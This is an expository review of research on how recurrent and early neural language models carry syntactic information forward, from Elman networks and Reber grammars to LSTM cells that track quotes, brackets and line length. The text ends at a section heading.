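# Anticipation of upcoming syntax in recurrent and early neural language models

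## What it means for a language model to anticipate syntax

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a sentence and assigns each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until those probabilities fit a large body of writing, without anyone supplying a grammar. To predict well, the model still has to account for sentence structure that spans many words. Whether a subject is singular or plural determines the form of a verb several words later, a clause that opens with "when" needs a main clause after it, and an opening bracket needs a closing one.

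Researchers who study the anticipation of upcoming syntax ask how a model trained only to predict the next word handles syntactic structure that is still unfinished. This research began with Jeffrey Elman's simple recurrent networks of about 1990 and was most active between 2015 and 2021, when researchers usually studied the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with a more durable memory. Transformers, which store earlier context differently, have since replaced recurrent networks in most language modelling. For both kinds of model, researchers ask whether the internal state only keeps what the model has read or also holds information for words it has not yet produced. The answer depends largely on how they define anticipation.

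### Next-word prediction and surprisal

A model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. At each token it computes a vector of activations, called the hidden state. A final layer turns this vector into one score per vocabulary item, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. During training, the model then receives the actual next token, and the penalty, or loss, is larger when the model gave that token a lower probability.

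Psycholinguists have their own name for this penalty. Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*, define the surprisal of a word as the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability given the hidden state just before it:

S(word) = −log₂ p(word | hidden state)

Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model gives "are" a probability of 0.20 and "is" a probability of 0.05. The surprisal of "are" is then 2.3 bits and that of "is" 4.3 bits. The difference of two bits means that the model gave "are" four times the probability of "is". Apart from the base of the logarithm, a word's surprisal is its contribution to the training loss, so experimenters who measure surprisal are using the same quantity that the model was trained to minimize.

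The example "The keys to the cabinet are" comes from Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. An English present-tense verb agrees with the head of its subject, here "keys", even though "cabinet" is nearer. An attractor is a noun that comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number. A model that always made the verb agree with the most recent noun would produce "The keys to the cabinet is", and would fail on every sentence whose last intervening noun is an attractor.

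### How the past reaches the prediction

A recurrent network reads one token at a time, using the same weights at each step. It combines the new token with its previous state to get a new state, then predicts the next token from that new state. Everything it retains about the sentence must fit in a state of fixed size. A plain recurrent network recomputes the whole state at each step, which makes it hard to preserve information over many steps.

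The LSTM adds a memory cell to each unit, a unit being one component of the state. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, write the update as:

c = f × c_prev + i × g

h = o × tanh(c)

Here c is the cell's content after the current token, and c_prev is its content before that token. The network computes f, i, o and g at every step from the current input and the previous hidden state. The forget gate f, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old content the cell keeps, from none at 0 to all at 1. The input gate i, in the same range, sets how much of the new candidate value g (between −1 and 1) goes into the cell. The output gate o sets how much of the cell's content passes into h, the hidden state used for the prediction.

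An idealised cell could carry the number of "keys" as follows. At "keys", f is 0, which clears the old content, and i is 1, which lets in a candidate of 0.9, standing for plural. Over "to", "the" and "cabinet", f stays at 1 and i at 0, so the cell remains at 0.9 despite the singular "cabinet". The output gate stays shut until "cabinet", the last word before the verb, where it opens and h rises from 0 to tanh(0.9), about 0.72, in time to affect the choice of verb form. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) describes this mechanism and reports two units in a trained network that roughly follow it. While the output gate is shut, the number is stored in c but missing from that unit's entry in h, so anyone inspecting an LSTM's state has to examine both.

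A transformer keeps a vector for every earlier position instead of a running summary of this kind, and it reads from those vectors by attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) describes attention in terms of queries, keys and values. The current position has a query vector, and every position has a key vector and a value vector. The model takes the dot product of the query with each key, scales it, and passes the results through a softmax to get weights. The output is the weighted sum of the values. A mask removes all later positions, so the model cannot use words still to come. When a transformer at "cabinet" has to predict the verb, attention can reach the vector at the word "keys" in one step, however many words lie between, whereas a recurrent network has to preserve the same information through every intervening update. The vector at "keys" contains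 only what the transformer computed when it processed that word.

Pari, Bahlous-Boldi and Agrawal (2026), in *Dynamic Compression in Recurrent Networks*, note that an ordinary recurrent model has to compress each input before it is clear how that input will be used, so its limited state ends up as a compromise among the possible uses. The problem is clearest when a model has to copy a text word for word. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved that a two-layer transformer can copy strings of exponential length, while a fixed-size state puts a hard limit on how much a model can copy. Agreement requires far less memory, since a single subject needs only one bit to mark it as singular or plural. It becomes harder when the model has to keep track of several subjects whose verbs have not yet appeared.

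### Three claims about "The keys to the cabinet are"

In the weakest sense, a language model anticipates syntax if its prediction for the next word fits the grammar of the sentence so far. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, the model gives more probability to "are" than to "is", as the plural subject "keys" requires. This sense of anticipation concerns only the model's output, and only for the next word.

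A stronger claim is that the state holds information needed only later. After "The keys to the", the next word will be a noun, an adjective or perhaps an adverb, and the fact that "keys" is plural has little bearing on which. If the state still encodes that "keys" is plural, it holds information useful mainly for predicting a later word, such as the verb.

An even stronger claim is that the state represents specific upcoming content, such as that a plural verb is due, that the verb will be "are", or where the clause will end. This requires more than storage, because the state must contain a separate representation of what is coming.

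In a recurrent network, differences in output can show that the state held information from earlier words. The inputs "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" are identical from "to" onwards. If the model's verb predictions differ between the two, its states must have differed at "to", "the" and "cabinet", because only the state can carry the difference forward. The argument fails for a transformer, whose vectors at "to" and "the" might not encode number, because attention can retrieve it directly from "keys" when the model predicts the verb. It is therefore fairly easy to show that a recurrent network's state holds something for later, but harder to determine in what form.

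The form is hard to pin down, because the grammatical number of "keys" is information about a past word that also determines part of what comes next. *Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension* (Kajikawa, Isono and Wilcox, 2026) bases a measure of memory load on this overlap. Older theories of human reading count the sentence parts a reader is still waiting for. At "Mary" in "The reporter who the senator who Mary met attacked ignored the president", one such theory counts five: three verbs and two missing objects. These theories separate the cost of storing such predictions from the cost of integration, which arises when new input resolves a dependency. Kajikawa and colleagues replace the count with a measure in bits. Each word contributes the amount by which its presence in the context lowers the surprisal of the rest of the sentence, averaged over possible continuations,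 and the load at any point is the sum of the contributions of all the words so far. Added up over whole sentences, the load averaged 303 bits for nested sentences like this example and 251 for versions without the nesting. They estimated these figures with BERT, a transformer that reads in both directions, so the figures describe the load a sentence imposes and not the contents of any recurrent state.

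Their definition treats keeping a relevant word and holding a prediction as the same thing. This is a reasonable way to measure load, but it doesn't test the stronger claim that the model represents the future. Better evidence for that claim would be similar internal states after different phrases that have the same syntactic consequence. For example, "the keys", "they" and "the boy and the girl" share few words, and the last contains two singular nouns, but all three require a plural verb. The model's states after these phrases would be similar if they encoded the need for a plural verb, but not if they only stored the nouns.

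### Why next-word training can reward information for later

It may seem odd that training on the next word should favour any of this, since the loss at "to" gives no credit for storing the number of "keys". The credit comes from elsewhere in the sentence. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the total cost as a sum of the costs at every step. The training signal, or gradient, from the cost at a late step t is in turn a sum over all earlier steps k, with terms of the form:

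(effect of state t on cost t) × (effect of state k on state t) × (effect of the parameters on state k)

The middle factor carries the error back through time. If the model gave "are" a low probability, the error passes back through "cabinet", "the" and "to", and adjusts both the weights that should have encoded the grammatical number of "keys" and the weights that should have preserved it. Each loss measures the prediction of one word, but that prediction depends on a state built up over the whole sentence so far.

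The middle factor is itself a product with one term per step. If every term shrinks the signal to 0.9 of its size, 12 per cent remains after 20 steps and half a per cent after 50. The LSTM was designed to address this vanishing gradient problem. Its cell update is a sum, so the error can flow back along the cell undiminished until it reaches a forget gate that was closed.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) describe a toy process in which a good predictor must keep distinctions that don't affect its prediction of the next symbol. The process emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random bit comes next. An observer who sees "10" cannot tell whether the next symbol is the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both should therefore give 0 and 1 equal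 odds. But the first observer can be certain that the symbol after that will be 0, while the second should give 0 a one in four chance. A recurrent network that merged the two situations into one state would predict the next symbol just as well but the following one less accurately, because it could not later recover the distinction.

A real network won't necessarily learn to anticipate syntax. Linzen and colleagues concluded in 2016 that training on next-word prediction was not enough for a network to learn agreement. But *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), a review of the field, cites later LSTMs that learned it in four languages with the same training objective.

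A model may compute a feature that helps predict later tokens without having learned it for that purpose. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for such features, which they test by blocking the gradient from later losses. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position that is irrelevant to the current prediction but useful for a later one. With breadcrumbs, the features that best serve the current prediction also happen to help with later ones. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, make "irrelevant" precise by calling a feature useless for the next token if some optimal predictor of that token does not compute it. They add that such features can also arise because the model uses the same weights at every position, so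 a feature that helps at one position can appear at another where it serves no purpose.

Both papers are about transformers, but their terms also help describe recurrent networks. A verb could come right after "keys" ("The keys are"), so the subject's number is worth computing there just to predict the next word, and a transformer that looks back from "cabinet" may be using a breadcrumb. No verb can come right after the second "the", but a recurrent network still has to hold the number there, which looks more like pre-caching. Alternatively, the network may hold the number only because a cell's forget gate stays near 1 by default, whether or not any later loss trained it to keep the number at that point.

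### Behaviour, probes and ablation

Behavioural evidence consists of the probabilities a model gives to chosen words. The experimenter writes sentences that differ in one respect and compares surprisals, or counts how often the correct verb form gets the higher probability. Futrell and colleagues choose words that should be surprising only if the model has kept track of a certain syntactic state up to that point. For example, a full stop should have a higher surprisal after "As the doctor studied the textbook" than after "The doctor studied the textbook", because "as" introduces a subordinate clause, which requires a main clause.

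A model can predict the correct verb form without using syntax. When Linzen and colleagues trained a network to predict the verb's number from only the preceding nouns, it erred on fewer than 5 per cent of cases from Wikipedia, since most subjects are close to their verbs. High accuracy on ordinary text is thus weak evidence of syntax, and the informative cases are the rare ones with attractors, nouns between the subject and verb that differ from the subject in number. Accuracy also ignores how strongly the model prefers the correct form, so probabilities of 0.11 for the correct form and 0.10 for the incorrect one count as much as 0.20 and 0.05.

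A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict some property, such as the subject's number, from the model's activations (older papers call it a diagnostic classifier). Researchers can use probes to examine the model's state at "to" or "the", which its behaviour doesn't directly reveal. But Wu and colleagues warn that a probe may learn the task on its own, and that its score means little without a baseline. Probes for upcoming words are also hard to interpret, because a probe that recovers the verb's number from the state at "the" may just have found the number of "keys".

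A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information the probe found. For example, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that a linear probe could recover the state of a hidden random process in Qwen3.5-9B, an open transformer model, but that the model's predictions reflected this information only imperfectly.

Ablation tests whether a network uses a particular part of its state. The experimenter fixes a unit, or a larger part of the state, at a value such as zero and measures how the network's performance changes. Lakretz and colleagues did this to every unit of their network, one at a time. A large and selective drop in accuracy is good evidence that the behaviour depends on the unit. The absence of a drop is weaker evidence that the unit is unused, since other units may carry the same information. No single ablation harmed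 accuracy on their easiest sentences, and the explanation was that other units also carried the number in a more distributed form. A drop can be ambiguous too, because a unit that controls when a memory can be accessed may be as necessary as the memory itself. The unit may also seldom be zero normally, in which case the unusual value could itself disrupt the network.

To show that a state holds information for a later word, an experiment has to ablate that information early and measure the effect on other words as well as the verb. Removing grammatical number from the state at "the" should change the model's prediction of the verb two words later, but not its prediction of "cabinet".

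## Early recurrent networks and agreement across an embedded clause

Jeffrey Elman's *Finding Structure in Time* (1990) describes the simple recurrent network, or Elman network, which adds a very simple memory to an ordinary three-layer network (input, hidden and output). The memory is a set of context units, one for each hidden unit. After each item in a sequence, the network copies each hidden unit's activation to its context unit. The hidden layer then receives this copy along with the next item.

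Elman trained these networks to predict the next item in a sequence. In one test the items were letters. The consonants came in random order, but each determined the vowels after it, so b always gave "ba" and d always gave "dii". After 200 passes through the sequence, the network's error was low on vowels and high on consonants, as expected given the consonants' random order. Each letter was coded as six bits, one of which marked consonants, and the network predicted that bit well even when it could not predict which consonant would come. Its state after "dii" must therefore have differed from its state after "di", although both end in the same letter. This is anticipation in the weakest sense, a correct prediction of the next item, and it requires only a short memory.

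### Training that never reaches back in time

At each step, training compares the network's output with the item that came next, and back-propagation, the standard method for tracing an error to the weights that caused it, adjusts those weights. In Elman's network the error passes from the output layer to the hidden layer and changes the weights leading into the hidden layer from the input and the context, but it goes no further. The copying connections have a fixed weight of 1, and the procedure treats the context as fixed input, like the current word. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, in an early conference paper on the same design, state that there is no back-propagation through the copied context and call the learning procedure completely local in time.

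An Elman network's training lacks the process Pascanu and colleagues describe, in which an error at a late word travels back and adjusts what the network computed at an early one. If an Elman network gets a verb wrong, the error can change how the network uses the context it has at the verb, but it can't correct the earlier step that failed to store the subject's number in that context.

The network can still build up longer memories one step at a time. The state after the second letter contains some trace of the first, because the context was part of its input. If that trace helps to predict the third letter, training strengthens it, and the next copy then carries information about two letters. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, tracked this process by comparing the network's outputs with the true letter probabilities given zero to six letters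 of context. Early in training, the outputs best matched the probabilities based on the current letter alone, and later those based on increasingly long sequences. The process can fail at any step where the trace doesn't help prediction, because training then does nothing to favour keeping it.

### Subject number across a relative clause

In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) tried the network on sentences with relative clauses. An artificial grammar generated them from a vocabulary of "boy", "girl", "cat", "dog" and their plurals, two names, the singular and plural forms of six verbs, "who" and a full stop. The vocabulary had no articles, so a typical sentence was "boys who Mary chases feed cats". Verbs agreed with their subjects. "Chase" and "feed" required an object, "see" and "hear" allowed one, and "walk" and "live" took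 none. Each word was a vector with a single bit switched on, so the vectors did not show that "boy" and "boys" were related or that either was a noun.

Elman trained the network in four phases of 10,000 sentences, with five passes through each set. The first set had no relative clauses, and the next three had them in 25, 50 and 75 per cent of sentences. In pilot runs, the network had failed to learn when trained on the full mixture from the start. After training, he compared its outputs on new sentences with the actual probability of each possible next word in that context. The average cosine between the two vectors was 0.852, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

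After "boys who Mary chases", the network predicted the main verb rather than a noun. "Chases" requires an object, but its object here, "boys", has already appeared. The main verb must also agree with "boys", even though the clause between them has a singular subject and verb. Elman reports that the network got the agreement right, though his text calls the predicted verb singular, evidently by mistake. One word earlier, after "boys who Mary", the network already favoured verbs that require an object. Elman's explanation is that "boys" had already appeared and could fill the object's role.

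To see how the network did this, Elman looked at its hidden state, a list of 70 activations. He used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of states varies most. The second of these directions tracked the number of the main subject. Two of his test sentences, neither of which was in the training data, were:

- boy who boys chase chases boy
- boys who boys chase chase boy

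Both sentences contain the words "who boys chase." Plotted along the second component, they diverge at the first noun, remain separate through the relative clause, and converge after the main verb.

This supports the second sense of anticipation, in which the state holds information needed only later. Correct agreement in a recurrent network already implies this, but the plot also shows that the difference mostly disappears after the verb, when it is no longer needed for grammar.

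The test is less demanding than it looks, because the network had to carry the number of the first noun through only one step at which it didn't help predict the next word. After "boy who", the next word can be a verb that agrees with "boy", as in "boy who chases", so the number is useful there. It is useful again after "boy who boys chase", where the next word is the main verb. The number has no bearing on the next word only after "boy who boys".

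Elman's network also kept distinctions that were unnecessary for predicting the next word. In "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", its states in the second relative clause differed from those in the first, although the same continuations were possible in both. Finding information in a state is therefore poor evidence that the network uses it. Elman did not test whether removing the second component impaired agreement, and he drew the plots from only a few sentences. He also found that the encoding of embedded clauses degraded after about three levels. Comparing "boy" with "boys" cannot distinguish the third sense, a representation of the coming verb itself, from a memory of the noun.

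### States that group by what comes next

Evidence closer to the third sense came from a simpler grammar, which Reber had devised for experiments on how people learn. Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, used it to generate strings of letters. The grammar is a small map of numbered nodes, with two ways out of each:

| Current node | First option | Second option |
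|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | T, go to 1 | P, go to 2 |
| 1 | S, stay at 1 | X, go to 3 |
| 2 | T, stay at 2 | V, go to 4 |
| 3 | X, go to 2 | S, end |
| 4 | P, go to 3 | V, end |

The string TXXVV, for example, goes from the start through nodes 1, 3, 2 and 4 to the end. The legal next letters are X and S after the first X, but T and V after the second, so a network that responded only to the current letter would confuse the two positions.

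Cleeremans and colleagues trained an Elman network with three hidden units on 60,000 strings generated by a grammar. They then tested it on 70,000 random strings, and it accepted the 0.3 per cent that were grammatical and rejected all the rest. When they grouped its hidden states by similarity, the groups matched the nodes of the grammar, regardless of which letter the network had just read. Each node determines every possible continuation, so the network had produced similar states after different sequences that allowed the same continuations. This similarity would be expected if a state represents upcoming structure.

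The match depended on the network being very small. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues found that a network with 15 hidden units made equally good predictions, but most nodes no longer corresponded to a single group of states, because the states also reflected the letter that had led to the node.

Some three-unit networks gave nodes 1 and 3 almost identical states. Both nodes allow the same next letters, S and X, but they lead to different places, and these networks could not tell the first X in a string from the second. Shai and colleagues' toy process, described earlier, also has two situations that call for the same next prediction but different later ones. Training on the next letter grouped states by what could follow them, but it did not reliably separate states whose continuations differed only later in the string.

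### A first letter that decides the last

The embedded Reber grammar poses a problem of long-distance agreement. Each string starts with T or P, continues with a complete string from a Reber grammar, and ends with the same letter it started with. If the middle is TXXVV, the two possible strings are TTXXVVT and PTXXVVP. At each point within the middle, the same letters are legal next in both strings. After the second V, the only legal letter is T in the first string and P in the second. If the opening letter no longer affects the network's state by then, the network will give T and P the same activation.

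Researchers ran the experiment twice with 15 hidden units, varying whether the middle of the string depended statistically on the first letter. In the "same odds" condition, every choice in the middle had even odds, whichever letter came first. In the "different odds" condition, the same middle strings were possible, but some were more likely after T and others after P. In the 1991 version, one choice in each branch had odds of 80 to 20, and the matching choice in the other branch stayed even. A prediction counted as correct or wrong if one letter had at least about 60 per cent of the total output activation, and as undecided otherwise.

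| Experiment | Same odds after T and P | Different odds after T and P |
|---|---|---|
| Cleeremans and colleagues, 1989 | No preference for the right letter | 66.9% correct, 11.3% wrong, 21.8% undecided |
| Servan-Schreiber and colleagues, 1991 | 75% correct, 6.3% wrong, 18.7% undecided | 100% correct |

All the test strings came from the grammar with the same odds, even for networks trained on different odds. The middle of a test string therefore gave those networks no clue to its first letter, so they must have carried that letter through. In the 1989 experiment, they did this well when the middle was short, but their accuracy fell to chance when it reached seven letters.

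A statistical difference in the middle of the string greatly helped Elman networks retain the early letter, but it was not strictly necessary. In the first row, the network lost the letter unless the material in between depended on it. In the second row, with a version of the grammar that had no loops, the 1991 network got three quarters of the strings right although the middle carried no information about the first letter. It had also trained for longer, on 900,000 strings averaging 6.5 letters, or nearly 6 million letters, compared with 2.4 million in 1989.

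Servan-Schreiber and colleagues explain the difficulty with two strings, PSSSP and TSSST. The states after P and T differ at first, and copying the state forward preserves some of that difference, even in an untrained network. But repeating the same letter reduces the difference by moving the state towards a fixed point, which an untrained network with 15 hidden units reaches after about eight steps. Training reduces it further, because the correct prediction after each of the first two S's is the same in both strings, and back-propagation tends to give similar states to inputs that call for similar outputs. The total error can rise after an initial fall, as the network improves on the middle letters and loses the information required to predict the last one. A network with 15 hidden units eventually solved this pair, after about 10,000 passes. More hidden units made learning faster, but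 training time grew exponentially with the number of S's.

If the odds of each letter in the middle of the string depend on the first letter, retaining that letter improves the predictions there too, so training at each step favors passing it on. Wu and colleagues would call the stored letter a breadcrumb, because it already helps with the current prediction. This kind of training does not directly encourage pre-caching, since no later error reaches the earlier step. If the odds in the middle do not depend on the first letter, the letter survives as a leftover trace, or because the weights that use it at the end of the string also apply in the middle.

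Cleeremans and colleagues argue that natural language resembles the easier case. In "The dogs that chased the cat are playful", the number of "dogs" already limits what can appear inside the clause, where "each other" could follow "chased" but "itself" could not. The argument is plausible, but they supported it with examples and did not measure how often real clauses depend on the subject's number in this way.

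The first letter made only a small difference to the network's internal state. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues found that states after the same middle letters were more alike, even when one string began with T and the other with P, than states at different points in strings with the same first letter. They use the term "shading" for this slight shift in a set of states that both kinds of string share. This is again evidence for the second sense of anticipation. It can't establish the third, because the first and last letters are the same, so a memory of having read T can't be distinguished here from a prediction that T will come.

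### What the LSTM changed

In *Long Short-Term Memory*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) first tested their new network on the embedded Reber grammar. They gave every choice in the grammar even odds, so the middle of a string again gave no clue to its first letter. The original LSTM cell had an input gate and an output gate but no forget gate. Its content changed only when the input gate let something in, and they reset the network after every string.

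A closed input gate stops the letters in the middle from overwriting the stored one. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also found that the network did not learn this grammar quickly without output gates because, they explain, storing the first letter would then interfere with the easier transitions in the middle.

The bigger change was that researchers could now train a network to keep information that was useless until the end of a string, which Elman's procedure could not do. Errors do not shrink inside a memory cell, so an error at the end of the string could reach the step where the input gate let in the first letter and adjust the weights that stored it.

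A run counted as a success only if the network predicted the legal letters correctly at every point of every string, in a training set and a test set of 256 strings each. LSTM succeeded in 148 of 150 runs, with success rates of 97 to 100 per cent depending on the learning rate and the arrangement of the cells. The successful runs needed between 8,440 and 39,740 string presentations on average. The success rates given for comparison were 0 per cent for Elman networks and 50 per cent for recurrent cascade-correlation, a method that adds hidden units during training. Both figures came from earlier papers, not from new runs under identical conditions. Under this criterion, an Elman network that got two thirds of the final letters right would still count as a failure.

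The LSTM's correct final prediction directly supports the first sense of anticipation. It also supports the second indirectly, because only the network's state could have carried the first letter to that point. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber did not examine whether the cells held the letter as a memory or as a prediction.

They also regarded this grammar as a borderline case, since its strings can be short enough for older methods to learn. In a harder test, a sequence began with x or y, continued with random symbols unrelated to the first, and ended with the same x or y. With a gap of 100 steps, the LSTM solved the task in all 18 runs, after an average of 5,680 sequences. Real-time recurrent learning, an older method that carries error information through time, had already failed on an easier version with a gap of 10.

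These tests presented one string at a time and cleared the network's state between strings. In *Learning to Forget* (2000), Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins found that the original LSTM failed on versions of such problems in which the input never stopped. They added the forget gate, which lets a cell clear its own contents, and the new network solved these versions easily.

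## Cells that track line length, quotes and brackets in a character LSTM

The early experiments used grammars with only a handful of letters or words, and the experimenters knew in advance which dependencies a network would have to learn. Karpathy and colleagues looked for similar memories in LSTMs trained on real text, where nobody had designed the dependencies. The weights of a cell that records whether the text is inside quotation marks are easy to write by hand, but it was less clear whether ordinary training would produce them.

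Their networks read and predicted single characters. Some learned from Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, about 3.3 million characters of English with little markup, and others from 6.2 million characters of Linux kernel source code, with the files in random order. Code has much stricter structure than a novel, since brackets and braces must match and programmers usually indent each nested block further than the one around it. The researchers set aside about 300,000 characters of each text for testing.

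The study compared plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs. The GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a simpler variant of the LSTM that has gates but no separate memory cell. Each kind of network had one, two or three layers and came in four sizes, from about 50,000 to 1.3 million parameters. LSTMs and GRUs performed about equally well, and both clearly beat the plain networks.

In training, errors were propagated back through at most 100 characters. Earlier characters could still influence the network's state, but the error could not correct how the network had processed them. This limit is far longer than in Elman's procedure, but because the network read one character at a time, it covered only about a line and a half of the novel.

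### A cell that runs down along each line

The lines of *War and Peace* in this file end about every 70 characters. The carriage return that ends a line has no grammatical role, but a model can predict it much better if it tracks its position in the line. One LSTM cell's value started high on each line, fell slowly with every character, and rose again at the next line break.

An LSTM could produce such a decline in more than one way. If the forget gate stayed at 0.98 and nothing new entered the cell, the cell's value would shrink by 2 per cent per character and fall to about a quarter of its starting value after 70 characters. The input gate could also let in a small negative amount at each step. Karpathy and colleagues plotted the cell's value over the text but did not work out which mechanism caused the decline.

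In text with a fixed line width, the number of characters since the last line break and the number remaining before the next one always add up to the same total. A cell that fell from 70 to 0 over a line would therefore carry the same information as one that rose from 0 to 70. To convert one count into the other, the network would need only the usual width, which it could store in its weights. A falling value therefore doesn't show that the cell represents something still to come, even though it looks like a countdown to the end of the line. Separating the two counts would require text with varying line widths, which researchers later used to study line breaking in a transformer, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

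Position alone also doesn't determine where a line ends. When text wraps between words, a line breaks early if the next word is too long to fit. After 66 characters of a 70-character line, "I" would fit but "immediately" would not, so predicting the break exactly requires some estimate of the next word, which the model has not yet read. There is no evidence of such an estimate in the line-length cell, and the 2015 study did not test for one.

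### A quotation held for 230 characters

Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, inside the parentheses after an "if" in the code, or inside strings and comments. Another became more active as the indentation of a block of code increased. In one example, the quote cell tracked a quotation for about 230 characters, more than twice the distance that errors could be backpropagated during training.

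Suppose a quotation opens at character 1 and closes at character 231. If the network gives the closing mark a low probability, the error can adjust how the network processes characters from about 131 onwards, but not how it processes the opening mark. Errors of this kind therefore couldn't have trained the network to store that mark for 230 steps.

Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell first developed on quotations shorter than 100 characters and then generalised to longer ones. This is plausible because a recurrent network applies the same weights at every step. The network can learn from a short quotation to switch the cell on at an opening mark, leave it on through ordinary letters, and switch it off at a closing mark. This rule does not depend on the quotation's length. Long quotations could also help if the network carries its state from one 100-character stretch to the next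 during training, as is usual. A stretch that starts in the middle of a quotation would then start with the cell already on, and an error at the closing mark could strengthen the weights that keep it on.

Their measurements of training fit this account but don't test it directly. Over the first three passes through the text, they compared the LSTM's predictions with those of simple networks that saw only the last one, two, three or more characters. The LSTM behaved most like the one-character network at first, then like those that saw two, three and four. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had found that Elman networks trained on their artificial grammar also came to use longer contexts gradually. Four characters is far fewer than 100, though, and nobody recorded when the quote cell appeared or how its range grew.

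The forget gates help explain how a cell could hold a value for so long. Many were above 0.9 much of the time, and a few almost always were, so those cells kept nearly all of their content from one character to the next. But even small losses compound over 230 characters. Unless the network also added to the cell's content along the way, a forget gate at 0.9 would leave practically nothing, and keeping half would require a value of about 0.997.

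Like the stored number of "keys", the content of the quote cell describes both the past (a quotation has opened) and the future (a closing mark is due). The cell probably also improves many predictions before the quotation closes, because people in novels say "I" and "you" more often than narrators do. In Wu and colleagues' terms, the cell's content would then be a breadcrumb at those points, useful both immediately and later.

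### Comparison with a model that sees 20 characters

Some cells appear to track long stretches of text. To check whether this helps the networks' predictions, Karpathy and colleagues compared the networks with a 20-gram model, which predicts the next character from counts of what followed the same 20 characters in the training text. When the full string is too rare, the model uses shorter ones. It cannot use any information from further back.

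The table gives the average loss per character on the test text, where lower is better.

| Model | *War and Peace* | Linux source |
|---|---|---|
| 20-gram | 1.195 | 0.889 |
| Best LSTM | 1.082 (three layers) | 0.840 (two layers) |
| Best GRU | 1.077 (three layers) | 0.829 (three layers) |

The paper's comparison lists the best recurrent network's loss as 1.077 on *War and Peace*, from a GRU, and 0.84 on Linux code, from an LSTM, although a GRU did slightly better on Linux too. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is normal in such training, the best LSTM gave the correct character, in geometric average, about 12 per cent more probability than the 20-gram model did on the novel and 5 per cent more on the code. The largest network files took up 11 megabytes, while the 20-gram model took up 3 gigabytes.

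These totals are only weak evidence of long memory, as the paper acknowledges. On *War and Peace*, the n-gram model did no better with 20 characters of context (1.195) than with seven (1.194), because most 20-character strings never recur, which makes their counts useless. A network can generalise between similar strings, so it could beat the 20-gram model while using no more than the last 20 characters. The n-gram model's smoothing method was also designed for words and may suit characters less well.

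Results for individual characters are more informative. In a character-by-character plot by Karpathy and colleagues, the LSTM's largest advantage on the novel was on the carriage return, followed by the space and the quotation mark. On the code, the ten characters with the largest advantages included the closing brace, parenthesis and square bracket, and the tab. One would expect these characters if the network were tracking lines, quotations and nesting. But the novel's ten also included the digits 7 and 8 and the letters d, y, k and n, which have no obvious connection with any open structure.

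The closing brace in the Linux code was the most direct test. Braces mark the start and end of a block, and the distance between them ranges from tens to hundreds of characters. Karpathy and colleagues grouped the closing braces in the test text by this distance and averaged the probability that each model gave them. At distances of up to 20 characters, where the opening brace was still within the 20-gram model's context, the LSTM did only slightly better than the 20-gram model. Beyond that, the 20-gram model's average probability stayed roughly constant, reflecting how often a closing brace occurs in such surroundings. The LSTM's advantage increased until the distance reached about 60 characters, then slowly shrank.

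Better generalisation over the last 20 characters can't easily explain this pattern by itself, since it should also help at short distances. The pattern is good behavioural evidence that the LSTM's state carried some information about the open block. The paper attributes the later decline to the difficulty of keeping track for so long. The measure may also contribute, because it is the probability of a brace at the exact point where it occurred. A network could keep perfect track of the open block and still assign the brace a low probability, because a long block might end at this line or the next.

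### Errors that longer memory would not fix

Karpathy and colleagues also measured how often these networks made errors, counting one whenever the model gave the correct character a probability below 0.5. By that standard, their best LSTM got 140,000 of about 330,000 characters in *War and Peace* wrong, or 42 per cent. They then went through these errors in stages, each time removing those that a particular improvement might have prevented.

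The stages removed the following shares of the errors:

- 18 per cent were characters that some n-gram model with at most nine characters of context predicted correctly.
- 6 per cent were in words that had already appeared in the recent text.
- 9 per cent were in words that were rare or absent in the training text.
- 37 per cent came directly after a space, a quotation mark or a line break, where the model had to guess how a new word would begin.

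These shares depend on the order of removal, so they are only a rough guide. Even so, the largest group has more to do with choosing the next word than with unfinished structure.

The LSTM often failed to make use of words it had just read. In "Jon yelled at Mary but Mary couldn't hear him", a network that failed to predict the letters of the first "Mary" usually failed on the second in nearly the same way. It could remember that a quotation was open for hundreds of characters, but it did not use a name it had read two words earlier. A name is harder to store than an open quotation, which takes one bit, because the network has to keep several letters in order and store them before there is any sign that the name will return. Karpathy and colleagues proposed letting the model attend to its recent history, which is broadly what transformers do.

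Increasing the size of the LSTM mostly improved short-range predictions. The best of the smallest LSTMs had about 26 times fewer parameters than the best LSTM overall and made 44,000 more errors, 36,000 of which a short n-gram model could have avoided.

### Cells chosen by eye

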